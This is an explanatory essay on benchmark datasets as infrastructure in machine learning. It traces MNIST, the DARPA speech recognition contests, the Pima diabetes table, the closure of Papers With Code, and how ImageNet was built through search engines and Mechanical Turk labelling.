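# Benchmark datasets as infrastructure in machine learning

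## What a benchmark is and how machine learning came to rely on them

A benchmark dataset is a shared collection of examples with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods on a task. In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, researchers mostly judge a new method by its benchmark score. In the textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) date this practice to the 1980s, when it took hold largely because funders had stopped trusting AI researchers.

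### The parts of a benchmark

One example is MNIST, the best-known dataset of handwritten digits. It consists of small greyscale images, each with a label that gives the correct digit, from 0 to 9. The dataset has a training set of 60,000 images, from which a model learns, and a test set of 10,000, which researchers keep apart for scoring.

Suppose two classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) have both learned from the 60,000. One is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each digit and picks the digit with the highest total. The other is LeNet-5, a neural network whose early layers respond to small shapes such as strokes and corners. Both then label the same 10,000 test images. The metric, the rule that turns their answers into a score, is the share of wrong answers:

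error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of test images, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer for image i, yᵢ is the label, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The linear classifier gets 1,200 images wrong, an error of 12.0%, and LeNet-5 gets 95 wrong, an error of 0.95%.

Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's makers, had posted these scores on a personal website by February 1999, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reproduce the list in the textbook chapter *Datasets*. It was an early leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their score on a benchmark. The best entry, a relative of LeNet-5, had an error of 0.7%, which was then the state of the art, meaning the best score reported so far.

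The separate test set matters because a model could score perfectly on its training set by memorising it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) sets out conditions under which the test error is a fair estimate of the error on new images. The test images must have played no part in building the model, they must be independent draws from the same source as the new ones, and there must be enough of them. Ten thousand is plenty to separate an error rate of 12% from one of 0.95%. It is barely enough at the top of LeCun's list, where the runners-up, at 0.8%, made ten more errors than the leader. Chance in which images were drawn would typically shift either count by eight or nine.

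Freiesleben and Zezulka divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, which specifies what the model must predict; a standard dataset, split into training and test portions; a metric; and a public leaderboard. People commonly use the dataset's name for the whole benchmark.

Many current benchmarks for language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text) combine several problems, datasets and metrics. Orr and Kang (2024) point out in *AI as a Sport* that the output of these models often has no single right answer to check against. Other benchmarks, including some for agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), require models to complete whole pieces of work. The guests on Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discuss examples, including long coding tasks and unsolved mathematics problems.

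### Research without scores

Researchers had shared test data on a small scale before the 1980s. Around 1960, several American laboratories were working on machines to read handwritten characters, and each tested its method on its own samples. Highleyman and Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but Highleyman and Kamentsky got 19.6% when they tested it on these cards. Bledsoe then reran the method, training on 40 of the writers and testing on the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split into training and test data. Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for copying and postage, but warned that they were an incomplete and temporary standard.

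The best-funded part of AI worked differently. Its money came mainly from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history drawing on 45 interviews, describes grants of two to three million dollars a year to a few leading groups, with few conditions. Some programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work. According to an official history quoted there, they judged it by how nervous the speaker was and how the other grantees in the room reacted.

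Speech recognition was a partial exception. DARPA set a challenge to recognise 1,000 words by 1976, and Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, won it, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. But the subject had a poor reputation among funders. In 1969 John Pierce, a respected Bell Labs executive, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, adding that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor."

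The wider collapse came in the 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules supplied by hand by specialists. Investors spent heavily on using them for hard problems such as medical diagnosis, where they made mistakes no doctor would make. One system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered a rule connecting such diseases to sex. Cheap personal computers also undercut the companies selling expert systems. By the late 1980s, start-ups were closing and grants were no longer easy to get. Researchers call such a slump an "AI winter".

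### The speech recognition contests

In 1985, Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, had only a small budget for speech recognition. By Koch and Peterson's account, he proposed to award it through a competition. Teams would build systems to transcribe recordings they had not seen before, the team whose system got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. This arrangement became known as the common task framework, in which researchers compete on one task with shared data, hidden test examples and automatic scoring.

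Charles Wayne has received most of the credit, but he seems to have taken over a test that a Commander Sears had already started. Wayne moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency and, according to Koch and Peterson, ran the first contest in 1987. However, the organiser's foreword to DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop that March, names "Commander Sears" as programme manager and mentions results from a dress rehearsal that month.

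The two contestants represented different approaches to speech recognition. Carnegie Mellon's system relied on knowledge that experts had written down. For instance, its pronunciation dictionary came from more than 150 rules about how sounds change in running speech. BBN, an engineering firm in Massachusetts, used hidden Markov models. These models treat speech as a sequence of unseen states, roughly the parts of each speech sound, and assign probabilities to the moves between states and to the sounds each state might produce. Training estimates those probabilities from recordings and their transcripts. To recognise a sentence, the program searches for the words most likely to have produced the signal. Linguists had dismissed this approach as "dumb engineering". According to Koch and Peterson, BBN's system had slightly higher word accuracy in 1987, and the statistical approach won decisively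 in 1988, when five more teams were invited.

The narrow win in March 1987 reflects the difference between the tests as well as the difference between the methods, because the two laboratories did not take the same test. Pallett (1988) gives the details in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. BBN's system was speaker-dependent and had trained on the voices of the four people who read its 100 test sentences. Carnegie Mellon's was speaker-independent, which is harder, and its 100 sentences came from ten other people. The October 1987 tests had 100 sentences in common. Both kinds of system were first tested on a single set in June 1988, with 300 sentences from 12 speakers.

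The evidence for the statistical approach is better after that. By April 1988 Carnegie Mellon itself had a new system, Sphinx, which also used hidden Markov models. Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989) had expected BBN's system to improve with several alternative pronunciations for each word. They report in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*, BBN's final report to DARPA, that it did best with one, because the statistical models already captured most of the variation. Sphinx's performance also "improved dramatically" when Carnegie Mellon removed the alternatives at BBN's suggestion. The report also claims the highest accuracy to date on the government's 1,000-word test, a kind of claim that is now familiar.

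### What entrants had to do, and why funders liked it

*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) sets out the rules for the first round. Pallett worked at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), the federal measurement agency that refereed the tests. The bureau gave both laboratories the same training recordings, sentences about naval operations that Texas Instruments had recorded, and sent out the test sentences in the last week of February. Each laboratory had to process all 100 test sentences twice, once with a grammar limiting which words could follow which and once without. It had to document its grammar and could not drop sentences that its system failed to parse. Three visitors then read 30 further sentences aloud at each site. The machines were slow, processing only three to five of these in half an hour.

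Even counting mistakes took some settling. By 1988 the bureau's software lined up the system's output with the correct transcript and counted three kinds of error:

word error = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

A system that transcribed "isn't" as "is not" made two errors, a substitution and an insertion. In March 1987 each laboratory still chose its own scoring software, and BBN's system printed "San Diego" as two words when the agreed convention was to write it as one.

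The first test set was not properly hidden either. The laboratories had it for about a month before the workshop. Under the rules they could not tune their systems on it, but they could rerun it to compare designs, and Pallett conceded that such heavy use "constitutes training on test material". BBN had also written the 2,200 sentences from which the test came, and both laboratories had the full list, so some of the grammars fitted the test sentences in advance. The bureau was stricter in the next rounds. It used standard scoring software from October 1987 and held back some recordings for later tests.

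Funders liked benchmark scores because no expert was needed to interpret them. An official could see which team was ahead and plot the best result from year to year without relying on the researchers' own description of their progress. Kenneth Ward Church, a language researcher quoted by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, called the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof", an answer to Pierce's jibe. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) go further and argue that no other kind of programme could have been funded at the time, at least in America. DARPA also gained influence, since it now chose the problems and decided how to break them into tasks. Koch and Peterson believe this shift eventually narrowed the field.

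Researchers complained at first, and one compared the evaluations to being back in first grade. But people who had objected to a test twice a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, because quick automatic scoring let them make a small change, keep it if the score improved, and try another. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA funding. In 1992 DARPA and NIST extended the format to document search through an annual series of workshops called the Text Retrieval Conference.

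### From contests to shared files

Benchmarks also spread through free sharing of datasets, without a referee or a prize. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets on a server that anyone could download from. The collection became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, later recalled that researchers took it up quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier findings on the same tasks.

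Most of the UCI datasets are small tables. The most popular, Iris, has four measurements for each of 150 flowers, and the task is to name the species. Few people use it because they are interested in irises. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that researchers can use real data to show that they did not invent examples to suit their method, and that using the same dataset as everybody else helps to answer the suspicion that they went looking for a favourable one.

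MNIST combined this kind of open access with a leaderboard. Koch and Peterson date it to 1993, at Bell Labs, while Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trace its introduction to a 1998 paper. LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Chris Burges made it from an older NIST collection, in which about two thousand Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and five hundred high school students had written the test digits. Models were therefore trained on one population's handwriting and tested on another's. They mixed the two sources, split them again, and scaled and centred every digit. This made the benchmark a fairer comparison of methods, and also made it easier than the older US Postal Service set, in which some digits are illegible even to people.

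For some years researchers used MNIST to compare new methods, and quite different kinds of methods held the best score at different times. Meanwhile, conferences began to host contests without DARPA or NIST, often with company sponsors, and a state-of-the-art score gradually became almost a requirement for publication at the main venues. The best models now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or 13 mistakes in 10,000, and researchers regard it as solved.

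Researchers used MNIST for two decades without knowing exactly how its makers had produced it from the NIST images. The precise procedure had been lost, along with 50,000 digits from the original test set. In 2019, Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou worked out the procedure by matching images from the two collections.

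## What it means to call a dataset infrastructure

Researchers could use MNIST without knowing exactly how it was made because they needed only the file and the knowledge that everyone else had the same one. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, argue that this kind of reliance makes benchmark datasets a form of infrastructure. They take the term from a branch of social science that applies it not just to things like railways and water pipes, but more widely to the built tools and arrangements that other work depends on and that users rarely notice while they function.

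### Where the concept comes from

An influential definition of infrastructure came out of a study of software that failed. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, describe the Worm Community System, a shared library of genetic maps, research notes and newsletters that computer scientists built in the early 1990s for about 1,400 biologists studying the worm *C. elegans*. Star and Ruhleder visited 25 laboratories and found that most of the biologists liked the system but did not use it. Many turned to the World Wide Web, which was spreading at the same time. Only a few came to rely on the system for their work.

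Star and Ruhleder ask when something is infrastructure, rather than what infrastructure is. A cook treats the water supply as part of making dinner, while a plumber treats it as the thing to work on. Star gave a harsher example in a 1999 essay, which Liu, Pawlicka-Deger and Smithies quote at length in *Critical Infrastructure Studies and Digital Humanities*. Stairs that most people climb without thinking are a barrier to someone in a wheelchair.

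Star and Ruhleder list eight features of infrastructure:

- Embeddedness: it sits inside other structures, social arrangements and technologies.
- Transparency: people do not have to reinvent it or put it together again for each task.
- Reach: it extends beyond a single event or site.
- Membership: newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join the community that uses it.
- Conventions: it shapes people's habits, and their habits shape it. Generations of typists learned the QWERTY keyboard, and computers inherited it.
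- Standards: it connects to other tools in a standardised way.
- Installed base: it grows on top of something older and inherits its limits, as optical fibres run along old railway lines.
- Breakdown: people notice it when it stops working, as in a power cut.

Early benchmarks fit this list well. Speech researchers came to run tests as part of their hourly routine, and they relied on shared standards, such as an agreed way to write "San Diego", to compare scores. MNIST inherited the limits of the older NIST collection, including its narrow choice of writers.

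In *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure* (2013), the anthropologist Brian Larkin defines infrastructures as objects that "create the grounds on which other objects operate", and adds that they do this as systems. A benchmark also works as a system, since a test set is of little use for comparing methods until people agree on a metric and publish their scores.

Larkin rejects Star's claim, repeated in many later studies, that infrastructure is invisible "by definition", calling it "flatly untenable" as a general description. In Mongolia, for example, electricity was such a powerful symbol of the modern state that people called it "Lenin's light". Benchmarks are hardly invisible either, since researchers advertise their scores and argue about them. But people tend to overlook how the dataset was made, including who produced the examples and what its makers left out.

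### Naturalization and inversion

Naturalization is the process by which people come to treat a made thing as given through routine use. Denton and colleagues borrow the term from Geoffrey Bowker and Star, whose book on classification examines the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's list of codes for diseases and causes of death. In *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice* (2002), Star points out that the list has codes for falling from a car or a commode but none for falling from an elephant. It covers addiction to absinthe but not to sniffing gasoline, a serious problem among young Aboriginal people in Australian cities. Anyone who fills in a death certificate has to choose from this list, whatever its authors intended.

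In *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), Denton and colleagues describe how researchers stop asking where a dataset came from. The makers decide what to collect, what to keep and how to label it. The paper that introduces the dataset reports only some of these decisions, and it often leaves out the people who labelled the examples, who may live in another country. Other researchers then build the dataset into their routines. The more they rely on it, the less they ask about how it was made, until they treat it as a neutral scientific object. Denton and colleagues add that machine learning textbooks give little or no space to constructing datasets, with exceptions such as the chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. In the case of MNIST, researchers actually forgot details of how the dataset was made.

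Infrastructural inversion means deliberately examining what normally goes unnoticed. The term is Bowker's, and Star and Ruhleder sum it up as "Substrate becomes substance." They cite a history by Yates (1989), which shows that the file folder was central to changes in how American companies managed and controlled their work. Applied to a benchmark, inversion means setting the scores aside and asking who paid for the dataset, where its contents came from and who chose the categories. Yadav and Bottou carried out a technical inversion when they reconstructed MNIST. Denton and colleagues want a historical and political one, which needs further argument.

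### Four roles for a dataset

Denton and colleagues (2020) describe four ways in which datasets act as infrastructure. First, a training set determines what a model learns and how researchers frame the problem. A classifier trained on MNIST can output only a digit, even when the input is a smudge or a letter. The makers of the dataset decided which answers were possible, and everyone who trains on the labels inherits that decision.

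Datasets also define progress. Once a subfield accepts a benchmark as the place to compare methods, researchers start to equate a higher score with an advance. The benchmark then influences which problems they work on.

A dataset can also serve as a model organism, a specimen that scientists study in place of a wider class of things. Biologists use fruit flies and *C. elegans* this way because they are fairly simple and easy to get and handle. Denton and colleagues cite Zeynep Tufekci's critique of social media researchers who used Twitter as a model organism despite its unusual users and distinctive features. Calling a benchmark dataset infrastructure does not show whether results on it carry over to the real task, which has to be tested by experiment.

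Finally, industry builds on methods developed on public datasets. Researchers move between universities and companies and take their methods with them. Companies have far more data than any public dataset contains, but Denton and colleagues write that researchers rarely see this as more than a difference of scale. The paper gives no example or citation for this empirical claim.

Using a dataset for training doesn't by itself show that it is infrastructure, because any training set determines what a model learns, even one that a single company uses once and then deletes. A dataset's role in measuring progress is more distinctive because it depends on many people using the same dataset and treating their results as comparable.

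### Standards, tools and paradigms

A technical standard is an agreed rule, such as the word error formula in the speech tests, and it can exist on paper without anyone following it. Infrastructure usually contains standards, but it also includes the things and people that put them into practice. The disease classification's list of codes is a standard. The classification works as infrastructure because death certificates and medical and insurance software rely on those codes.

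A dataset can be a tool or infrastructure, depending on how people use it. Star and Ruhleder borrow from Yrjö Engeström the idea that a thing becomes a tool for a particular person in a particular activity. Someone who downloads the Iris table to check that a program runs is using it as a tool. The table is infrastructure to the extent that people in many places can compare their results on it without arranging a common test.

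A scientific paradigm, in Thomas Kuhn's sense, is a set of model solutions and shared assumptions from which a research community learns what good problems and answers look like. People with rival paradigms can share infrastructure. Carnegie Mellon's rule-based approach and BBN's statistical approach relied on the same training recordings, and researchers likewise used MNIST for quite different kinds of method.

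Denton and colleagues blur this distinction when they call certain datasets "paradigmatic", meaning those that researchers associate with the rise of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. A dataset may well have helped deep learning prevail, but that historical claim needs its own evidence, since a dataset can be infrastructure for several approaches at once.

### Some hard cases

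A dataset that one group uses once is not infrastructure, because it has no reach, but it can become infrastructure later. Larkin, following the historian Thomas Hughes, explains that infrastructures typically begin as small, separate technologies with different standards, and then one comes to dominate or several join into a network. Research on handwritten characters was at this early stage around 1960, and Highleyman and Kamentsky's punch cards took it a small step further.

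Secret test sets are harder to classify as infrastructure. Entrants could not see the speech recordings that the National Bureau of Standards held back, but they knew the recordings existed and had every reason to think about them, so the recordings were not invisible in the sense the theory intends. Transparency in Star and Ruhleder's sense, however, only requires that people do not have to reassemble the thing for each task, and the bureau spared entrants that work. The hidden recordings therefore belonged to an infrastructure that also included the scoring software and the bureau's staff. If a company keeps a test set to itself and no outside work depends on it, it is infrastructure within that company at most.

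A software library, which is ready-made code that other programs can use, also meets the definition, so datasets are not unique in being infrastructure. A library can also make a dataset more infrastructural by including it. TorchUncertainty, for example, includes code that automatically downloads the Pima diabetes dataset from OpenML, a public archive. A comment in the code describes the task as predicting diabetes from clinical measurements and the features as all numeric. The measurements came from women of a Native American community in Arizona.

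### The Pima Indians Diabetes dataset

The historian Joanna Radin learned of the Pima dataset from a mathematician who was helping the electricity company Con Edison predict fires beneath New York's manholes. The mathematician had tested algorithms on several free datasets, including Pima. *Digital Natives* (Radin, 2017) traces where the dataset came from.

The people whom outsiders named Pima call themselves Akimel O'odham, or River People. They farmed along the Gila River using canals until the 1870s and 1880s, when non-Native farmers built dams and diversions upstream and cut off their water. In the decades of famine that followed, the government sent canned and processed food. An anthropologist had reported only one case of diabetes in the population in the early 1900s. But in 1963 researchers from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), who had come to study arthritis, were surprised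 by how common diabetes was. From 1965 they asked every resident aged five or older to be examined about every two years. They planned to continue for ten years, but the study lasted more than forty.

In 1988 a group from the NIH and Johns Hopkins University turned some of these records into a table for testing ADAP, an early neural network. The table covers 768 women aged 21 or older and gives eight attributes for each, including age, number of pregnancies, blood pressure and body mass index. The researchers trained the program on 576 cases and used it to forecast which of the other 192 women would develop diabetes within five years. They justified using this population partly by saying that the reservation made it easy to identify. Vincent Sigillito of Johns Hopkins donated the table to the UCI repository in 1990, and by March 2017 its page there had nearly 260,000 views.

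Most of those users were not particularly interested in the Akimel O'odham. David Aha, who founded the repository, told Radin that people liked the table because it was small and simple and dealt with a topic that seemed important. Its missing values also appealed to them, since real data have gaps. This is a clear case of naturalization, because a record of one community's illness became a convenient set of numbers that researchers could use to improve a program for predicting fires.

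In 2009 the Gila River Indian Community, whose members supplied the data, passed a medical research ordinance that requires researchers to state who will own the data they collect. The ordinance grew out of wider grievances, including other researchers' reuse of tissue from Indigenous people without consent. Radin asked to speak to the community's representatives, got no reply, and treats their silence as a legitimate refusal. The article therefore cannot report what they think of the dataset. Radin also warns against calling the dataset a model organism, as Denton and colleagues do with benchmark datasets in general, because the comparison hides the people who supplied the data and still live with the disease.

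The table also has a flaw that resembles a small breakdown, since some women have a blood pressure or body mass index of zero, which is physically impossible. Yet according to *PimaIndiansDiabetes*, the documentation for a copy in the statistical language R, the UCI index listed no missing values. The documentation also notes that the data no longer seem to be available from UCI, but they remain in use because copies survive in R and at OpenML.

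The Pima table thus meets most of Star and Ruhleder's criteria, but researchers who want to test an algorithm on a small table could fairly easily replace it with another from the UCI repository. The repository as a whole, which had over 1,000 citations by the end of the 2000s, is better described as infrastructure than any one of its files.

### The closure of Papers With Code

A larger breakdown came in July 2025, when Meta closed Papers With Code, a free website that linked research papers to their code and collected benchmark scores. According to Coursera's *papers with code*, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched the site in 2018, and Facebook, now Meta, bought it in December 2019, when it had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. Researchers kept it up to date by submitting their own work.

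Papers with Code arranged its leaderboards by task, dataset and metric, so anyone could look up the best score for a given combination and find the code behind it. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), the leaderboards are gone and the old address leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Programs that had fetched scores from the site also needed a new source. Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) lists substitutes and notes that a final copy of the data remains on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but receives no updates. The closure interrupted the public record of the best scores but did not remove the benchmark datasets themselves.

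The day after Papers with Code closed, Hugging Face announced a partnership with Meta to replace it, and in May 2026 a Hugging Face engineer launched a revival under the old name. Niels (2026) reports in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that it had about 3,000 results after the first week. The engineer started with models in Transformers, the company's own software library, so the new record also builds on an installed base. In a separate post, Niels explained that AI agents read the papers and generate the leaderboards, while Niels alone checks the results.

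The episode fits the idea that people notice infrastructure when it breaks, but it is weak evidence of how much they depended on it. None of these accounts measures the effect on research, and Codesota has a reason to stress the loss because it presents itself as the site's successor. Machine learning research continued during the ten months between the closure and the revival.

### Whether the concept is too broad

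The word "infrastructure" now covers so much that it is hard to say what it excludes. Denton and colleagues apply it to all "conceptual and material tools" that make knowledge work possible, which could include algebra. Bowker and colleagues (2010) mention help desks among the services that people call information infrastructure. Larkin shows how far the term can extend with the example of a computer, which depends on electricity and on the user's education. Computers in turn control the electricity supply, which also depends on oil, financial markets and labour.

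Larkin accepts that infrastructures are not simply "out there". Calling something infrastructure is a "categorizing moment", in which the analyst chooses which parts of a network to examine as causes and which to leave out. Denton and colleagues adopt this view in their 2021 article. The view is a reasonable defence of using the word to direct attention, but a reader may still want to know what they learn about a dataset when it is called infrastructure rather than just "widely used".

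Calling a dataset infrastructure implies that it becomes naturalized, so that knowledge of how it was made fades as more people use it. If it were merely popular, one might expect its flaws and history to become better known. MNIST supports the first prediction, while the Pima table is a mixed case. Few of its users seem to have known where it came from, but some noticed the impossible zeros, and the R documentation cites 1995 and 1996 work on the data.

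Calling a dataset infrastructure also implies that it will be hard to withdraw, because other things have come to depend on it. The surviving copies of the Pima table are an example. Popularity alone does not imply this, since people can quickly abandon something popular when a better alternative appears.

Infrastructure also affects people who do not use it. Star describes a young Dutch researcher who would not submit an article to a new interdisciplinary journal because a citation index did not cover the journal. The researcher's department needed indexed publications to prove its impact to its funders. If benchmarks work the same way, researchers whose problems have no accepted benchmark should find it harder to publish, however good their work is. Counting a dataset's users would miss these researchers, just as it misses the Akimel O'odham.

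These predictions could be wrong. If researchers readily replaced flawed datasets with better ones, and the communities that used a dataset most also knew most about how it was made, it would be enough to call these datasets "widely used."

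## How ImageNet was built and what its makers took for granted

Denton and colleagues apply the idea of infrastructure to one dataset, ImageNet, in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*. ImageNet holds more than 14 million photographs in about 20,000 categories, and researchers used it through the 2010s to train and compare programs that recognise objects in pictures. A team at Princeton and Stanford, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, built the dataset and described their methods in papers, slides and talks, so readers can compare the criticism with what the team did.

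### A set of pictures for every noun

Li took ImageNet's categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller began in 1985 to model how the mind organises vocabulary. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into a "synset" and arranges the synsets in a tree, so that a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, which is a kind of mammal. According to *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025), Li moved into an office at Princeton in January 2007 next to Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had worked on WordNet for 20 years. Fellbaum's group had given up on a plan to find one picture for every word, and Li wanted hundreds for each.

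When Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) announced ImageNet, they aimed to collect 500 to 1,000 pictures each for most of WordNet's 80,000 noun synsets, or about 50 million in all. ImageNet's main predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 pictures.

Taking categories from WordNet saved ImageNet's makers the work of drawing up their own, but it also left people who studied language to decide which things count as separate kinds. ImageNet had 147 categories of dog by 2009. It later had 2,832 categories of people, some of them slurs, and the makers removed most of these categories after critics drew attention to them.

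The plan was so large because Li believed that a program, like a child, needs to see many examples before it can recognise something at a glance. In their retrospective talk *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017) describe their aim as shifting the field's focus from modelling to "data. Lots of data." Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project as a graduate student, told Schwarz that "prestige comes from building models" and that most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be interesting. According to Denton and colleagues, senior faculty at Princeton discouraged Li, and reviewers of her federal grant applications wrote that the project's only redeeming feature was that she was a woman. Russakovsky, now a professor at Princeton, credits the university with encouraging junior staff to think big, though.

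### Ten thousand candidates per category

To find pictures, the team sent the words in each synset to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the team varied the wording. For example, because WordNet defines a whippet as a small, slender dog of greyhound type, they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per category.

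*The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) points out that the paper does not name the search engines. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), a shorter history for general readers, says the team also took pictures from photo-sharing sites such as Flickr. Li later described switching network addresses to get past some sites' defences against automated copying.

Most of the candidate images did not show the intended subject. Deng and colleagues put the average accuracy of image search at around 10%, a figure they took from work on an earlier dataset, TinyImages. Li (2010) reported 26% for mammals in slides titled *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*. Accuracy varied widely by animal, with about 80% of results correct for bottlenose dolphins but only 4% for walruses.

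### Nineteen years of clicking

Somebody had to go through the candidates and pick out the good ones. The team first thought of students, and Li's slides show the calculation that put an end to this idea:

40,000 categories × 10,000 images × 3 checks ÷ 2 images per second = 600,000,000 seconds ≈ 19 years

The estimate is for one person clicking day and night. At 40 hours a week, the work would take about 80 years. Li concluded that no graduate student would want to do the project.

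The team also considered having an algorithm sort the pictures to reduce the human work. They dropped the idea because, as Li and Deng put it, machine-made datasets "can only match the best algorithms of the time." A program from 2007 choosing pictures of cats would tend to keep the ones that programs could already recognise and discard the difficult ones, which a benchmark needs most.

In the summer of 2008 the ImageNet team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small tasks and pay people for each one they complete. With between a hundred and a thousand people working at once, the estimated time for the work fell from 19 years to between one and ten weeks. It took longer in practice, but ImageNet still grew from no pictures in July 2008 to 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010. In all, 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part.

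A worker saw a page of candidate pictures with the definition of a synset and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on the pictures that contained the object. The instructions were to select a picture even if the object was partly hidden or other things were present. A photograph of a dog on a sofa could therefore pass as either a dog or a sofa, and Luccioni and Crawford cite later research that traced pictures with several valid labels to this instruction. Some workers did not read the definitions, which could be unexpected. One synset for "box" meant a marked area on a baseball field, and one for "keyboard" meant a rack for hanging keys. The team added a quiz on the definition to catch workers who had not read it.

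The workers often disagreed. Deng and colleagues show the answers of six people who were asked whether three pictures contained a Burmese cat. All six said yes to one picture, four said yes to another, and they split evenly on the third. The makers settled these disagreements by vote and required more agreement for difficult categories. For each category, at least ten people voted on a sample of pictures, and the makers used these votes to estimate how reliable a given combination of votes was. A single yes meant an 85% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only a 69% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. With three yes votes and no dissent, the chances rose to 99% and 90%. Each remaining picture then went to one worker after another until its estimated chance of being correct passed a set threshold.

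A separate group of people checked 80 of the categories for the makers and judged 99.7% of the pictures to be correct. By the autumn of 2011, ImageNet contained 14,197,087 pictures in 21,841 categories. This was well short of the planned 50 million pictures, but far larger than any comparable dataset that people had checked by hand.

### From a poster to a contest

ImageNet received little attention when it came out in 2009, with 3.2 million pictures. The team presented it as a poster in a corner of a conference centre in Miami Beach and, according to Hanna and colleagues, handed out pens and keychains with the ImageNet logo to attract interest.

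To encourage use of the dataset, the team started a yearly contest in 2010, in partnership with PASCAL VOC. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues later described the contest in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It used only a small part of ImageNet. ImageNet's slides for the first year list 1,000 categories, 1.2 million training images and a test set of another 150,000 images collected for the contest. The organisers withheld the test labels, much as the National Bureau of Standards had withheld recordings in the speech contests. They said success would provide techniques for indexing and searching images.

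The main score was the top-5 error, the share of pictures for which none of a program's five guesses matched the label. Allowing five guesses partly solved the problem of pictures with several objects, because a program could name both a dog and a sofa.

For two years the best entries used familiar methods, in which researchers designed by hand the features a program should look for. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a neural network, later called AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

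The winners described their network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It learned its own features from the pictures and had 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even on ImageNet, that was about 50 parameters for every training image. With the few thousand pictures in earlier datasets, such a network would have been much more likely to memorise its examples than to learn anything general. The team trained it on graphics processors, which made the calculations fast enough to be practical.

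Within a few years, nearly everyone working on image recognition had turned to deep learning. By 2016 the best top-5 error was about 3%, and the number of entries had grown from 35 in the first year to 172. People often credit ImageNet with this change, and Russakovsky told Schwarz that "without the data, you can't get the results." But the winning entry also needed its network's design and faster processors, so no one can tell from the contest how much the data contributed. Denton and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks were already making progress in speech recognition before 2012.

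In their 2017 talk, Li and Deng list the return of neural networks under "Unexpected Outcomes". They also note that relatively few researchers had used the WordNet tree, which Li had considered as important as the pictures, and that most still trained on about one million of the 15 million images. The contest subset was thus the part of ImageNet that most clearly became infrastructure.

### Fifteen texts

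Denton and colleagues call their study a genealogy, meaning a history of how practices took shape under particular relations of power. They examined 15 papers, talks and articles. Ten are by or about ImageNet's makers, and five are later works by other researchers. None is by a labeller, mainly because hardly any such texts exist.

The method, critical discourse analysis, involves reading texts closely for what they assume and leave out. It can show how the makers justified ImageNet in public, but it is less suited to showing what they privately believed. It is also less suited to showing how widely other researchers agreed, since Denton and colleagues chose influential texts rather than a representative sample. Luccioni and Crawford nonetheless call the article the most in-depth commentary of its kind on ImageNet.

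### Is more data always better?

Denton and colleagues argue that after 2012 researchers came to treat the need for more data as an axiom. They cite papers with the phrase "unreasonable effectiveness" in their titles. In one of these, from 2016, Li and her colleagues reported that pictures gathered from the web can give very good results even without carefully checked labels. Researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon went further in 2017, using 300 million pictures from an internal Google collection but saying little about where they came from. Other researchers built MusicNet and ShapeNet, and a 2018 blog post announced that language processing's "ImageNet moment" had arrived. Denton and colleagues conclude that people had begun to accumulate data as "an end in itself".

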